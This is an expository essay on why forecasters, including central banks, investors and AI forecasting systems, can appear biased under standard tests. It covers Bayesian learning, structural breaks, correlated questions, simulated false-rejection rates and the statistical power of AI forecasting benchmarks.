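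Central banks faced a similar problem when inflation rose in 2021. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter by Roman Frydman's co-author Morten Tabor, describes how the Swedish central bank kept forecasting a return to its 2% target while inflation kept rising. Nearly every major central bank made large errors in the same direction, forecasting too little inflation. For the United States, *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanovic, 2026) attributes the failure mainly to models estimated on data from the calm decades before it. Re-estimating the models on data from the 1970s closes much of the gap between forecast and actual inflation. The relevant data therefore existed, but a forecaster in early 2021 would have needed a reason to prefer the 1970s to the thirty quieter years since.

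Errors are harder to excuse when they recur under conditions the forecaster can see. A 2025 study by Eleonora Granziera, Pirkka Jalasjoki and Maritta Paloviita, summarised in Tabor's newsletter, found that the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts were unbiased on average. But when inflation was above 1.8%, they were too low by 0.10 to 0.37 points, even with the 2021–22 surge left out. The forecasts returned to target too quickly, as a forecaster's do when he uses 0.86 in a regime where the right number turns out to be 0.9. The bank, though, could see when inflation was high, and it had more chances to notice the pattern than Lewis's traders. It does have some defence, because the researchers estimated the 1.8% threshold afterwards.

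### Change that nobody could assign a probability

Many behavioural economists prefer a psychological explanation of predictable errors. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found that individual forecasters over-react, as Broer and Kohlhas also found. It explains this with the theory of "diagnostic expectations", which holds that people give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news makes more representative.

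If forecasters have a fixed tendency of this kind, the slope from regressing forecast errors on revisions should stay about the same over time. Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH*, estimated this regression separately for 24 inflation forecasters between 1969 and 2014 and found that the coefficients shifted. They argue that this rules out a constant bias, and also rational expectations in an economy that switches between regimes with fixed probabilities, because both imply constant coefficients.

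In *Muth's Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty*, Frydman and Tabor (2022) attribute the apparent systematic errors in forecasts to economic changes to which no one can assign a probability in advance. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921. Frydman and Tabor build it into a standard model of inflation by letting its parameters shift in ways that need not recur.

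In Hajdini and Kurmann's view, a rational forecaster knows every possible regime and the right odds of moving between them. The forecaster's errors therefore cancel in the long run, and an evaluator who knows the odds can calculate how large a slope would arise by chance. But if the next regime may be one that nobody has ever seen, there are no right odds to know. The errors then need not cancel, however long the record, and the evaluator can't calculate the slope to expect from chance.

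The shifting coefficients don't show which view is right. Frydman and Stillwagon's prediction of constant coefficients applies to the long run. Hajdini and Kurmann show that, in records of realistic length, fixed odds of switching also produce slopes that rise and fall. Breaks in a 45-year record are therefore stronger evidence against a constant bias than against recurring regimes. Evidence that the slopes never return to their earlier values would help, but half a century contains too few regimes to establish this.

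Researchers also disagree about when the breaks happened. Frydman and Tabor's later work, described in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, used an algorithm to search for breaks in the average forecasts and found a significantly positive slope only from 1972 to early 1974. Joshua Stillwagon's *Professional forecasters do not commit timeless errors* (2026) applied a different break test to averages from the same survey and, according to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*, found under-reaction only after 1999. In earlier work on investors' expectations, Frydman and Stillwagon (2018) acknowledged that adding more variables to their model might change the breaks they had found.

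Stillwagon's results for individual forecasters suggest that unforeseeable change does not fully explain their errors. After allowing for breaks, he found a negative slope, indicating over-reaction, in every regime. These slopes were significant at the 1% level, but the estimate for the whole period had hidden them. The breaks coincided with changes of leadership at the Federal Reserve, which Tabor takes as a sign that real uncertainty about new policies drove the errors. That uncertainty could explain why the size of the errors changed. But unforeseeable changes should make forecasters look too cautious at some times and too bold at others, so over-reaction under every Fed chair looks more like a habit.

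An older result fits the unstable-world view better. In 1984, Victor Zarnowitz found that about 70% of individual inflation forecasts in one survey of professionals failed a test for bias, compared with about 20% of forecasts of real output. If the forecasters simply reasoned badly, we would expect them to reason badly about output too. Zarnowitz blamed structural change, which had made inflation especially hard to predict.

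### What counts as a break for an AI system

A new policy regime can put an AI forecaster in the same position as Lewis's traders. Equitable Growth's *What is the relationship between inflation, interest rates, and economic growth* reports that Kevin Warsh, recently confirmed as chair of the Federal Reserve, has publicly supported lower interest rates. A system that learned from decades of Fed decisions has to judge whether policy will change. If it gives a lasting change a 30% chance, its interest-rate forecasts will tend to be too high if the change comes and too low if it doesn't. Either way, its errors will tend to have the same sign until it has seen enough decisions to be sure, so dozens of interest-rate questions from that period provide little more evidence than a single observation.

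Changes in the data can make a sound forecast look wrong even when the world hasn't changed. Hajdini and Kurmann compare forecasts with economic figures as they stood at the time, because later revisions can reflect reclassification and information that forecasters didn't have. If a statistical agency changes how it measures unemployment after an AI system has made its forecast, scoring the forecast against the new series wrongly counts the effect of that change as the system's error. If the agency announced the change beforehand and the system could have read the announcement, the error is the system's own. Replacing the model behind a forecasting service also creates a break in the record, because the forecaster itself has changed. An evaluator who pools the errors from before and after the replacement may find a slope that describes neither model.

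The sudden changes that most often affect a language model's forecasts are those that happen after its training ends. Axios' *The economic assumptions that broke* (2026) reported in July that many of the assumptions behind forecasts for inflation, hiring, trade and growth had collapsed within six months. A model whose training ended in late 2025 would still rely on them if it had no search tool. Its forecasts could be sound given the information it has, and the fix is to give it newer information. A search tool only partly solves the problem. It can show the model that inflation has risen, but the model's estimate of how quickly inflation usually fades still comes mostly from older data, as the central banks' estimates did in 2021.

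A model that forecasts as though nothing has happened since its training ended is still making a mistake if it has today's date and its approximate training cutoff. Those dates are evidence that it has missed months of news, so it should allow for changes it can't see, usually by giving less extreme probabilities.

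## Why do the errors of a rational learner look predictable afterwards?

Lewis's currency traders erred in one direction because the economy had changed and they needed time to be sure of it. Learning can leave the same kind of record in a world that never changes. Suppose an event happens on 90% of occasions, and a forecaster who doesn't know this watches ten of them. The forecaster starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives this probability for the next occasion:

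forecast = (times the event happened + 1) / (10 + 2)

If the true rate is 90%, the event happens nine times in the ten trials on average, so the average forecast is 10/12, or about 0.83. An evaluator who knows the true rate finds the forecasts 7 percentage points too low on average and calls the forecaster timid. If the true rate is 10%, the average forecast is 2/12, or about 0.17, and the same forecaster looks too bold. For any true rate, the average error (the true rate minus the forecast) is (2 × true rate − 1)/12. Averaged over all the rates in the prior, the error is zero.

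The forecaster could not have seen the bias that the evaluator finds. After nine successes in ten trials, it can't tell whether the true success rate is 90%, or 75% with a little luck. If we weight every possible rate by how likely it was to produce that result, the average is about 0.83.

The forecaster could remove the bias by reporting the raw frequency, such as 0.9 after nine successes in ten trials, but its forecasts would be worse overall. Averaged over the prior, the squared gap between the forecast and the true rate would rise from 0.0139 to 0.0167. The raw frequency is more accurate when the true rate is near 0 or 1 and less accurate in between, and the forecaster doesn't know which case applies.

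The standard regressions are misleading here too. Suppose a thousand forecasters each watch their own ten trials of the 90% event. Some see eight successes and some see ten, so their forecasts differ, but the event has the same 90% chance of happening on each forecaster's next trial. Regressing outcomes on forecasts therefore gives a slope of about 0, as if the forecasts contained no information. If each forecaster had faced a different event, with rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the slope would have been about 1.

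### Share prices that nobody could have corrected

In 1993, the economist Allan Timmermann showed that when investors must estimate how dividends behave, returns can look predictable and prices can look too volatile. *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency* (Lewellen and Shanken, 2002) extended the argument to a market where everyone follows Bayes' rule.

In the simplest case, a share pays a dividend that varies randomly around a fixed average. Investors don't know that average, so they estimate it as the mean of past dividends. They also ignore risk, so with an interest rate of 5%, the price is the estimated dividend divided by 0.05. If the true average is 5 cents, the share is worth $1.00.

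Suppose dividends have happened to average 6 cents over the first 19 years. The price is then $1.20, and investors expect it to stay there. The next dividend will average 5 cents, a cent less than they expect. When they add it to their record, their estimate falls by a twentieth of a cent and the price falls by a cent, so shareholders do 2 cents worse than they expected. If past dividends had averaged 4 cents, the price would have been 80 cents and shareholders would on average have done 2 cents better than they expected.

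High prices therefore tend to come before disappointing returns, and a researcher with a long record will find the pattern. The investors know about it too, but to profit from it they would need to know whether past dividends had been above or below the true average, and their best estimate of that average is the mean of those same dividends. The researcher's regression compares each price with the mean of the whole record, including years after the investors traded.

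Prices also look too volatile. If dividends have a standard deviation of 10 cents, then even after 100 years the price can easily be anywhere from 60 cents to $1.40, although the share's true value has never changed. Investors weighted each dividend correctly, but a researcher might conclude that they over-reacted.

A test can mislead even if it uses only past data. In an example from Lewellen and Shanken, an investor holds a share whenever past dividends have averaged less than some cutoff, and otherwise holds a safe asset. Whatever the true average dividend, this rule makes a profit on average over repeated histories. Yet an investor who follows Bayes' rule and has seen the dividends never expects a profit from it.

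The paradox depends on the investors' diffuse prior, which spreads belief evenly over all numbers without limit. No real process could generate average dividends that way. With an ordinary prior that is correct, profits at some true values must cancel losses at others. In the ten-trial case, someone who bets on the event whenever the forecast is below 50% will profit on average if the true rate is 90%, though the forecast will rarely be that low, and lose on average if the true rate is 10%.

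The diffuse prior also helps to explain one of their most striking results. In 2,500 simulated markets of 15 shares, they tested whether expensive shares earned less than their risk warranted. The average t-statistic was −3.75, and researchers usually treat a value above 2 or below −2 as statistically significant. But all 15 shares had the same true average dividend, so every difference in price was noise. Investors who expected the shares to be broadly alike would have ignored much of that noise.

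A more realistic version has weaker effects. Lewellen and Shanken simulated about 75 years of dividends whose growth rate changed between one and five times, and regressed returns on the ratio of dividends to prices. When investors had the right prior for each new growth rate, learning still made returns look somewhat predictable, but the average t-statistic was at most about 1, compared with a t-statistic of 2.27 in US data from 1941 to 1997. They are cautious about this comparison and don't claim that learning explains any particular pattern in the stock market.

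### Hundreds of clues at once

Martin and Nagel (2022), in *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, give investors a correct prior but a much harder problem. There are N companies, and investors can see J characteristics of each one, such as its size or its past profits. Dividend growth depends on these characteristics:

growth = X g + e

X is a table with a row for each company and a column for each characteristic, g is a list of J unknown weights, and e is noise with a variance of 1. Investors know that each weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance θ/J, where θ is the variance of the predictable part of growth. Dividing by J keeps total predictability the same however many characteristics there are. Investors ignore risk and the interest rate is zero, so a share's return is the investors' forecast error. One period stands for about a decade.

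Investors could estimate the weights by ordinary regression, but this works badly when J is close to N. If the two are equal, the regression fits the last period's growth perfectly, including the noise, and the next forecast then has twice the error variance of someone who knew the weights. The correct prior tells investors to shrink their estimates toward zero. When the characteristics are uncorrelated and on the same scale, investors with t periods of data should multiply each regression estimate by

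1 / (1 + J/(Nθt))

With 1,000 companies, 500 characteristics, θ = 1 and one period of data, investors keep two-thirds of each estimate. With ten characteristics, they keep 99%.

Investors who shrink their estimates use too little of the real information in each characteristic and still mistake some noise for information. Shrinking more reduces the second error but increases the first. The correct prior gives the best compromise but can't eliminate either error.

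A researcher now comes along and regresses the next period's returns on all J characteristics. This is an in-sample test, because it fits the supposed bias on the same returns that it uses as evidence. If investors had known the weights, the test statistic would average J, with a standard deviation of √(2J). With learning, and uncorrelated characteristics, it averages

J × [1 + 1/(t + J/(Nθ))]

In the example with 500 characteristics, that is about 833 instead of 500. The researcher expects a standard deviation of about 32, so the typical result is more than ten standard deviations too high.

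The excess exists even with a single characteristic, but chance variation hides most of it. After four periods of learning, a test at the 5% level would reject about 8% of the time. The total excess grows in proportion to the number of characteristics, J, while the chance variation grows only with the square root of J. The probability of rejection therefore approaches one if J and the number of companies, N, grow together. In Martin and Nagel's simulations with 1,000 companies, the test rejected more than 90% of the time when there were over 500 characteristics, even after four periods of learning.

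Testing one characteristic at a time doesn't solve the problem. In another simulation, Martin and Nagel adjusted the tests so that there would have been a 5% chance of twenty or more false findings if investors had known the weights. When investors had to learn the weights, the chance was 25% for 50 characteristics and about 80% for nearly 1,000. These patterns really are in the returns, unlike those produced by data mining, in which researchers try many tests and report the lucky ones. But investors could have known about them only by seeing later returns.

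The apparent predictability disappears, on average, in an out-of-sample test, which fits the pattern on one period and checks it on another. Suppose a researcher estimates which characteristics predict returns and then trades shares on that basis in a later period. If investors have used the right amount of shrinkage, the expected profit is zero because two effects cancel exactly. Investors may have underweighted a characteristic that predicted high returns earlier, in which case it should continue to predict high returns. Or the earlier success may have been noise. Investors will have learned from that noise too and given the characteristic too much weight, so it should now predict low returns.

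These effects don't cancel if the prior is wrong. When Martin and Nagel gave investors a prior with half the correct variance, the researcher's strategy made money because the investors ignored too much real information. With double the correct variance, the strategy lost money.

Even with a correct prior, the expected profit is zero when averaged over all the weights the prior allows, just as the bias in the ten-trial case is zero when averaged over all the rates. Real history has only one set of weights, and the expected profit for that set may not be zero. Martin and Nagel therefore warn that an ordinary t-test on the strategy's profits would have the wrong error rate.

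### What happened with real shares

Martin and Nagel then tried to predict US stock returns from 238 variables. These were each share's monthly returns over the previous ten years, excluding the most recent month, and the squares of those returns. Investors could in principle have seen all of this data at the time.

The regression, fitted to the whole period from 1971 to June 2019, reproduced several well-known patterns. Shares that had done well over the past year tended to keep doing well, while gains from earlier years tended to reverse. Shares that did well in a given month also tended to do well in the same month of later years.

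For the out-of-sample test, they fitted the regression to a moving twenty-year window and used it to choose shares for the following month. The in-sample profits were stable and always clearly positive, while the out-of-sample profits were much smaller and often close to zero. Returns were somewhat predictable out of sample in the early decades, but in the ten-year windows ending between 2014 and 2019 the average profit was less than two standard errors above zero.

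The learning model predicts this gap, but so do other explanations. A regression would also do worse on new data if it had fitted noise, or if it had found a real mistake that traders later corrected. Martin and Nagel present the exercise as an illustration rather than a formal test. They suggest that the early predictability may reflect how hard it was, decades ago, for investors to process so much price history.

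Language models face a similar problem because they also forecast from a very large number of features. Any phrase in a question, or in the articles a search tool returns, might be relevant, but only a few hundred questions may have resolved. An evaluator could label each question by topic, region, wording and deadline, then regress the model's errors on those labels. They might find that the model was too confident about elections and too doubtful about product launches. With enough labels, they would probably find some pattern like this even if the model had made the best possible use of its training data.

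The parallel has limits. Martin and Nagel assume that their investors discount weak clues by the right amount, but a language model may not. The investors also keep learning, whereas a language model with fixed weights doesn't unless someone shows it how its earlier forecasts turned out. It can therefore fail an out-of-sample test that a rational investor would pass. In the ten-trial case, a forecaster who settles on 0.83 and never updates will stay 7 points too low, and an evaluator who observes more trials will eventually notice. The evaluator can use that pattern to correct later forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecaster misread the original ten trials.

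### Why learning can take a lifetime

Slow learning may explain why professional economic forecasters still make predictable errors after decades of data. In simple models, a rational learner gets close to the truth quickly, but Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) argue in *Learning About the Long Run* that some features of the economy are much harder to learn than these models suggest.

Their main example is the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They treat it as the sum of a permanent part, μ, and a temporary part, x. Shocks to the permanent part last forever. Of the temporary part, a share ρ carries over from one quarter to the next. If forecasters knew both parts, their forecast for h quarters ahead would be

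μ + ρ^h × x

Suppose the rate falls from 5% to 4%. A forecaster who thinks the whole fall is temporary, with ρ at 0.76, expects the rate to rise to about 4.67% in a year. One who thinks the fall is permanent expects the rate to stay at 4%. Forecasters see only the rate, not its temporary and permanent parts, so they have to learn ρ and γ, the share of the variance of new shocks that comes from permanent ones.

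Farmer and colleagues gave simulated forecasters a prior in 1951 and had them update it by Bayes' rule on the actual interest-rate data. They then ran the usual tests on these simulated forecasts and on the average forecasts of real professionals from 1981 to 2019:

| Test | If forecasters knew the true process | Professionals | Simulated learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error, four quarters ahead (percentage points) | 0 | −0.70 | −0.51 |
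| Slope of error on previous error, one quarter ahead | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Slope of outcome on forecast, four quarters ahead | 1 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Slope of error on revision, three quarters ahead | 0 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The learners reproduce every failure, although they exaggerate the apparent under-reaction in the last row. When the central bank cut rates, as it did in 1985–87 and 2001–03, both the learners and the professionals kept expecting rates to recover and were wrong in the same direction several times in a row.

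Learning is slow in this model because quarterly movements reveal little about the long run, and because forecasters can attribute persistent movements either to a temporary part that fades slowly or to a larger share of permanent shocks. In a simulation with known true values, forecasters' estimates that started too low were still well below the truth after almost 70 years. However, their prior for ρ was far off, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which put the true value of 0.95 more than five standard deviations away.

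The direction of the mistake in the prior determines which bias appears in the tests. When the prior implied too little persistence, the slope of errors on revisions three quarters ahead averaged +0.41, which looks like under-reaction. When it implied too much, the slope averaged −0.53, which looks like over-reaction. When the prior's most likely values were the true ones, the slope was 0.01.

Farmer and colleagues also applied the approach to the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of US economic growth, with less success. When the office forecast higher growth four years ahead, actual growth tended to be lower. The slope of outcomes on forecasts was −0.42, and the simulated learners came close to this at −0.38. But the learners overestimated growth two years ahead by an average of 1.65 percentage points, while the office's average error at that horizon was 0.27 points, which could easily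 be due to chance.

### Learning or a fixed habit?

Stock analysts who forecast company earnings show a similar pattern. Their errors are serially correlated, meaning that one quarter's error helps to predict the next. *Predictability in Financial Analyst Forecast Errors* (Markov and Tamayo, 2006) compared two explanations. One is that analysts don't know how earnings behave and learn about it rationally. The other is that they fixate on a seasonal random walk, a simple rule that forecasts earnings equal to those of the same quarter a year earlier.

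Fixation and learning can both produce a run of errors in the same direction. Suppose a company earned $1.00 a share last spring, and its earnings in each of the latest two quarters were 20 cents a share higher than a year earlier. An analyst fixated on the rule forecasts $1.00 for this spring. A learner who isn't sure whether the improvement will last might forecast $1.10. If it does last, both forecasts are too low, but the learner's errors should shrink as evidence accumulates, while the fixated analyst's should not. Using simulations and real data, Markov and Tamayo found that the actual pattern of errors fits learning better than fixation on this rule or another dogmatic belief.

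Taipliadis (2025), in *Heterogeneous Responses to Signals and the Predictability of Forecast Errors*, reports that forecast revisions are weak predictors of analysts' errors out of sample, as the learning explanation would lead us to expect. But Taipliadis also argues that analysts give too much weight to private information and too little to public information. The weak predictive power of revisions doesn't rule out a bias that involves other variables.

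The distinction between learning and fixation is also not clear-cut, because a fixated analyst can still be updating rationally in the narrow sense. An analyst who is certain of the seasonal rule gives it a prior probability of 1, which Bayes' rule can never revise. Most people would still call the behaviour irrational, but they would be objecting to the prior.

### Can a convenient prior excuse anything?

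A defender who is free to choose the forecaster's prior can make almost any forecast look rational. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance of success at 60% after seeing nine successes in ten trials is following Bayes' rule if the prior was equivalent to thirty earlier trials, half of them successes. The interest-rate simulations raise the same worry, since one prior produces under-reaction and another over-reaction. Learning convincingly explains the errors only if something other than those errors determines the prior.

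In Martin and Nagel's model, the prior is correct because the true weights are drawn from it. They also use outside evidence to choose how wide the prior is. Earlier research on analysts' forecasts implies that, over ten years, the predictable variance in companies' growth is at least 0.4 times the unpredictable variance, so they set the ratio somewhat higher, at 1. Relying on this evidence leaves little room to adjust the prior to get a desired result, but it doesn't show what real investors believed.

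Lewellen and Shanken's basic model uses a diffuse prior, a standard choice not tuned to the data, though few investors would really regard all possible dividends as equally plausible. Lewellen and Shanken acknowledge that testing whether a market is rational may require making an assumption about investors' priors and judging which priors are reasonable. Markov and Tamayo limit the use of learning as an explanation in another way, by requiring it to fit the evidence better than a specific alternative.

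The interest-rate study is the most open to the objection, because Farmer and colleagues searched for the prior that best reproduced the professionals' errors and only then argued that it was reasonable. That prior has a mean of 0.76 for ρ, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and a mean of 0.09 for the permanent share of shocks. They point out that it still allows a wide range of possibilities. But by the end of the period, the learners' estimate of ρ was about 0.9, two standard deviations above the prior mean.

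Farmer and colleagues' better argument is historical. Yields on long-term British government bonds never rose above 6% between 1727 and 1951, and the United States had been on a gold or silver standard for most of its existence. A forecaster in 1951 could have known this and had good reason to expect large movements in interest rates to fade. But Farmer and colleagues start their data in 1951 because monetary policy before then was fundamentally different, and a forecaster who recognised this should have relied less on the earlier record.

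Forecast accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. When Farmer and colleagues gave the learners a much wider prior, the typical size of the errors was almost the same. But the forecasts matched the professionals' pattern of errors less well, and the behaviour of bond yields much less well. So if the professionals held the narrower prior, they lost little accuracy by doing so, and the main evidence that they held it is the pattern of errors it is supposed to explain.

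## How often would a well-calibrated forecaster fail the same test?

A significance test at the 5% level should wrongly find bias in only one well-calibrated forecaster in twenty. Many ordinary tests produce far more of these false rejections. One common reason is that evaluators count related questions as independent evidence.

Suppose 500 questions fall into 25 clusters of 20, and each cluster depends on a single event such as an election or a market crash. Let ρ be the correlation between the forecast errors on any two questions in the same cluster, and suppose errors in different clusters are unrelated. With n questions in clusters of m, the variance of the mean error is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the questions were independent. The number of independent questions that would carry the same information is therefore

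effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 500 questions carry as much information as 500/6.7, or about 75, independent questions. An evaluator who ignores the clusters gets a standard error 2.6 times too small, and a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated forecasters rejects about 45% of them. Writing more questions about the same 25 events hardly helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 25/0.3, or about 83.

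In an election, the correlation might come from the polls. If they overstate one party's support by three points everywhere, that party does worse than expected in all the close races, and a forecaster who used the polls sensibly makes twenty errors in the same direction. The correlation can also come from asking about one thing repeatedly. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench collects up to eight forecasts on each question it generates from a data series. If the errors on those eight had a correlation of 0.5, together they would provide less evidence than two independent questions.

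Evaluators can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the errors within each cluster and testing the 25 averages. But a record shows only the correlations produced by events that happened, so bank failures look independent in a decade without a banking crisis.

### Putting a rational forecaster through the test

When the dependence is too complicated for a formula, evaluators can find the false rejection rate by simulation:

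1. Write down one or more worlds that could plausibly have produced the record, including rare events that didn't occur in it, the odds of a structural break and the links between questions.
2. Generate thousands of histories from each world, all as long as the real record.
3. In each history, have a rational forecaster make predictions using only what it could have known at the time.
4. Run the evaluator's test on every simulated record, with the same exclusions and the same significance level.
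5. See where the real result falls among the simulated ones.

The real record is little evidence of bias if the rational forecaster does at least as badly in 30% of simulated histories. If it does so in only 0.1% of them, either the real forecaster is biased or the simulated world is wrong.

The choice of world matters a lot for the twenty banks from the first section. Suppose that one year in ten brings a crisis in which each bank has a 32% chance of failing, and that in other years the chance is 2%. The average is still 5%, so a forecaster who can't see a crisis coming should still say 5%. But the chance of a year with no failures rises from 36% to 60%. Even if such a year were certain under a rival view, observing one would favour that view by only 1/0.60, or about 1.7 to one.

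For yes-or-no questions, a shortcut is to keep the system's actual forecasts, assume they are correct, and draw the outcomes at random from them thousands of times. An event forecast at 5% happens in about 5% of the draws. The draws can therefore include a crash that never happened, which a bootstrap that resamples the real questions cannot produce. The evaluator still has to specify how the outcomes depend on one another, for example by letting one simulated crash settle every question it would decide.

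This exercise also gives a fairer benchmark than zero for the expected calibration error. With 350 independent questions spread evenly over ten bins, the share that resolve yes in each bin of 35 varies by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected calibration error of about 5 percentage points.

### Inflation forecasters who could not be biased

Andolfatto, Hendry and Moran (2005), in *Are Inflation Expectations Rational?*, applied this method to the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression of outcomes on forecasts. They built a model economy in which people have rational expectations and the central bank changes its inflation target about once every ten years without announcing it. Interest rates also move for temporary reasons, so people must infer which movements reflect a new target (a signal-extraction problem).

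The simulation generated 1,000 histories of twenty years each, and a test at the 5% level checked whether the intercept was 0 and the slope was 1 in each history. The test rejected rational expectations in 17.1% of histories for forecasts one quarter ahead and in 38.1% for forecasts a year ahead. The typical year-ahead slope was 0.76, which an evaluator would take to mean the forecasts were too extreme.

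Andolfatto and colleagues had expected the hidden target to be the main cause. When they let people see the target, however, the rejection rates fell only to 12.5% and 34.0%. They then removed monetary shocks from the model altogether and varied the length of the record:

| Length of record | False rejections, one quarter ahead | False rejections, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 17.7% | 41.2% |
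| 40 years | 14.4% | 29.7% |
| 62.5 years | 13.1% | 20.7% |
| 125 years | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Much of the problem is that inflation moves slowly. When it jumps unexpectedly, the forecast made just beforehand turns out too low, and later forecasts are higher. Those later forecasts raise the average for the whole record, so the forecast made before the jump is low by comparison. Low forecasts therefore tend to coincide with positive errors in the regression, although nobody could have used the pattern at the time. When Andolfatto and colleagues made the economy's shocks fade much faster, the rejection rate for one-quarter forecasts fell to 5.7%, about what it should be.

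For year-ahead forecasts, the false rejection rate was still 17.6%. People in the model make these forecasts every quarter, so consecutive forecasts overlap by three quarters, and 80 forecasts cover only about twenty separate years. Andolfatto and colleagues used a standard correction for this overlap, but the remaining false rejections suggest that it works poorly in short records.

A test that rejects 38% of rational forecasters and 80% of biased ones still provides some evidence of bias, since a rejection is about twice as likely for a biased forecaster as for a rational one. But an evaluator who reports that rejection as significant at the 5% level greatly overstates the evidence.

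Real data show a similar pattern. Andolfatto and colleagues cite results for the Livingston Survey, a long-running survey of American economists, in which the test rejected unbiasedness for 1960–80 and for 1980–97, but not for the two periods together. Small samples could explain this, but so could real biases in opposite directions, since the economists tended to forecast too little inflation while it was rising and too much while it was falling.

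### Replacing the textbook threshold

Evaluators can judge real forecasters against the results a rational forecaster would get. Hajdini and Kurmann did this for the US survey forecasts whose apparent biases came and went. They drew 1,000 sets of parameters from their estimated model of the economy, to allow for uncertainty about the model itself, and simulated 200 histories from each. In each quarter, they picked the central bank's regime at random, using the model's probabilities for that quarter. The p-value is the share of simulated slopes that are at least as far from the simulated average as the slope in the real data.

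The new p-values differ from the ordinary ones in both directions:

| Regression | Slope | Ordinary p-value | Simulated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation error on current inflation, 1983–2019 | −0.17 | 0.017 | 0.290 |
| Inflation error on revision, 1970–2019 | 1.01 | 0.029 | below 0.001 |
| Inflation error on revision, 1983–2019 | 0.11 | 0.617 | 0.278 |
| Output growth error on revision, 1970–2019 | 0.72 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
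| Output growth error on revision, 1983–2019 | 0.51 | 0.092 | below 0.001 |

Simulation can strengthen the evidence against rational expectations as well as weaken it. In the first row, the simulations produce a wider range of slopes than the textbook formula implies, so a result that appeared significant is unremarkable. In the regressions on revisions, the simulated range is narrower than the usual standard errors imply, so the case against rational expectations gets stronger.

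Three of the four regressions on revisions strongly reject the hypothesis of rational expectations. Hajdini and Kurmann's conclusion that the test does not decisively reject it therefore rests on the regressions on current values and on the ten-year windows, where most of the real slopes fall within the range that contains 90% of the simulated slopes. Average forecasts can under-react when each forecaster has private information, so the strong rejections don't show that individual forecasters reasoned badly.

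The result also depends on the simulated world. In a simpler model of output growth, Hajdini and Kurmann could fairly easily make the rejections disappear by assuming that regimes change more often and that their odds are less certain. Choosing a world after seeing the result is as suspect as choosing a convenient prior, so it is better to choose several in advance and report the result for each.

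In *Forecast Rationality Tests in the Presence of Instabilities* (2016), Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan offer a test that needs no model of the economy. The evaluator runs the rationality regression on every window of a fixed length, computes the usual test statistic for each, and keeps the largest. The largest of many statistics is often high by chance. With ten separate windows, each tested at 5%, a rational forecaster would have a 40% chance of failing at least once. Rossi and Sekhposyan therefore calculate a stricter threshold, which depends on the window's length relative to the whole record.

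Their test can detect a bias that changes sign and cancels out over the full period, as may have happened in the Livingston Survey. When they applied it to forecasts by the Federal Reserve and private forecasters, they found more evidence against rationality than earlier tests had. But the test can still reject the forecasts of someone who correctly allowed for a regime change that didn't happen, because their errors are predictable within the window. A rejection therefore shows that the forecasts were biased for a time, but not whether the forecaster could have known.

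### What a non-significant result can hide

Making a test fairer to rational forecasters often reduces its power, which is the chance that it detects a bias of a given size. Suppose an AI system says 80% about events that happen 75% of the time. With 500 independent questions, a test at the 5% level detects this overconfidence about 78% of the time. If the 500 questions are correlated and provide only as much information as 75 independent ones, the test detects it about 21% of the time, so a system that passes could easily be overconfident.

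It is best to work out the power before the forecasts begin. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, do this for a benchmark in which AI agents forecast questions from Polymarket. They define an agent's edge as the market's Brier score minus the agent's. For an 80% chance of detecting an edge with a one-sided 5% test, the agent needs about

n = 0.139 / edge²

resolved predictions. That means about 350 for an edge of 0.02 and about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01.

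The formula assumes that outcomes are close to even odds and that the agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points, however small its edge. It therefore overestimates how many questions are needed to detect a careful agent's edge. If an agent's probabilities are right whenever it disagrees with the market, its edge is the square of the disagreement. A ten-point disagreement then gives an edge of 0.01, which about 620 questions are enough to detect. The formula also treats questions as independent, so it underestimates the number needed when their errors are positively correlated. If the errors on the seven questions in each of the benchmark's rounds had a correlation of 0.3, the 350 predictions would have to increase to about 970.

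Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated a contest of 350 predictions per agent. Three of the agents based their forecasts on the true probabilities, and all three beat the market by between 0.003 and 0.005. None of these margins was statistically significant, so an evaluator would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of significance that the agents had no skill.

Comparisons between people and machines have the same weakness. In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, Wilson reports, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a p-value of 0.935. This is weak evidence that the teams were equally good, because the two figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6.5 points in the professionals' favour to 6 points in the bots'. The tournament had at least an 80% chance of detecting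 a gap only if the gap was about 9 points or more.

In the spring tournament, the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. Metaculus warned that this "should not be confused with a tie". To show that two teams are equally good, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as equal, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. The spring result would pass with a margin of five points but not with a margin of three. The result does leave little doubt that the bots have improved, because they trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and the gap has since narrowed by about four standard errors.

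The professionals scored better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A cautious forecaster would have this kind of record against a bolder one, losing a little whenever the expected outcome happened and gaining a lot when it didn't. If the bots' caution explains their record, a few more or fewer surprises could have changed which team came out ahead.

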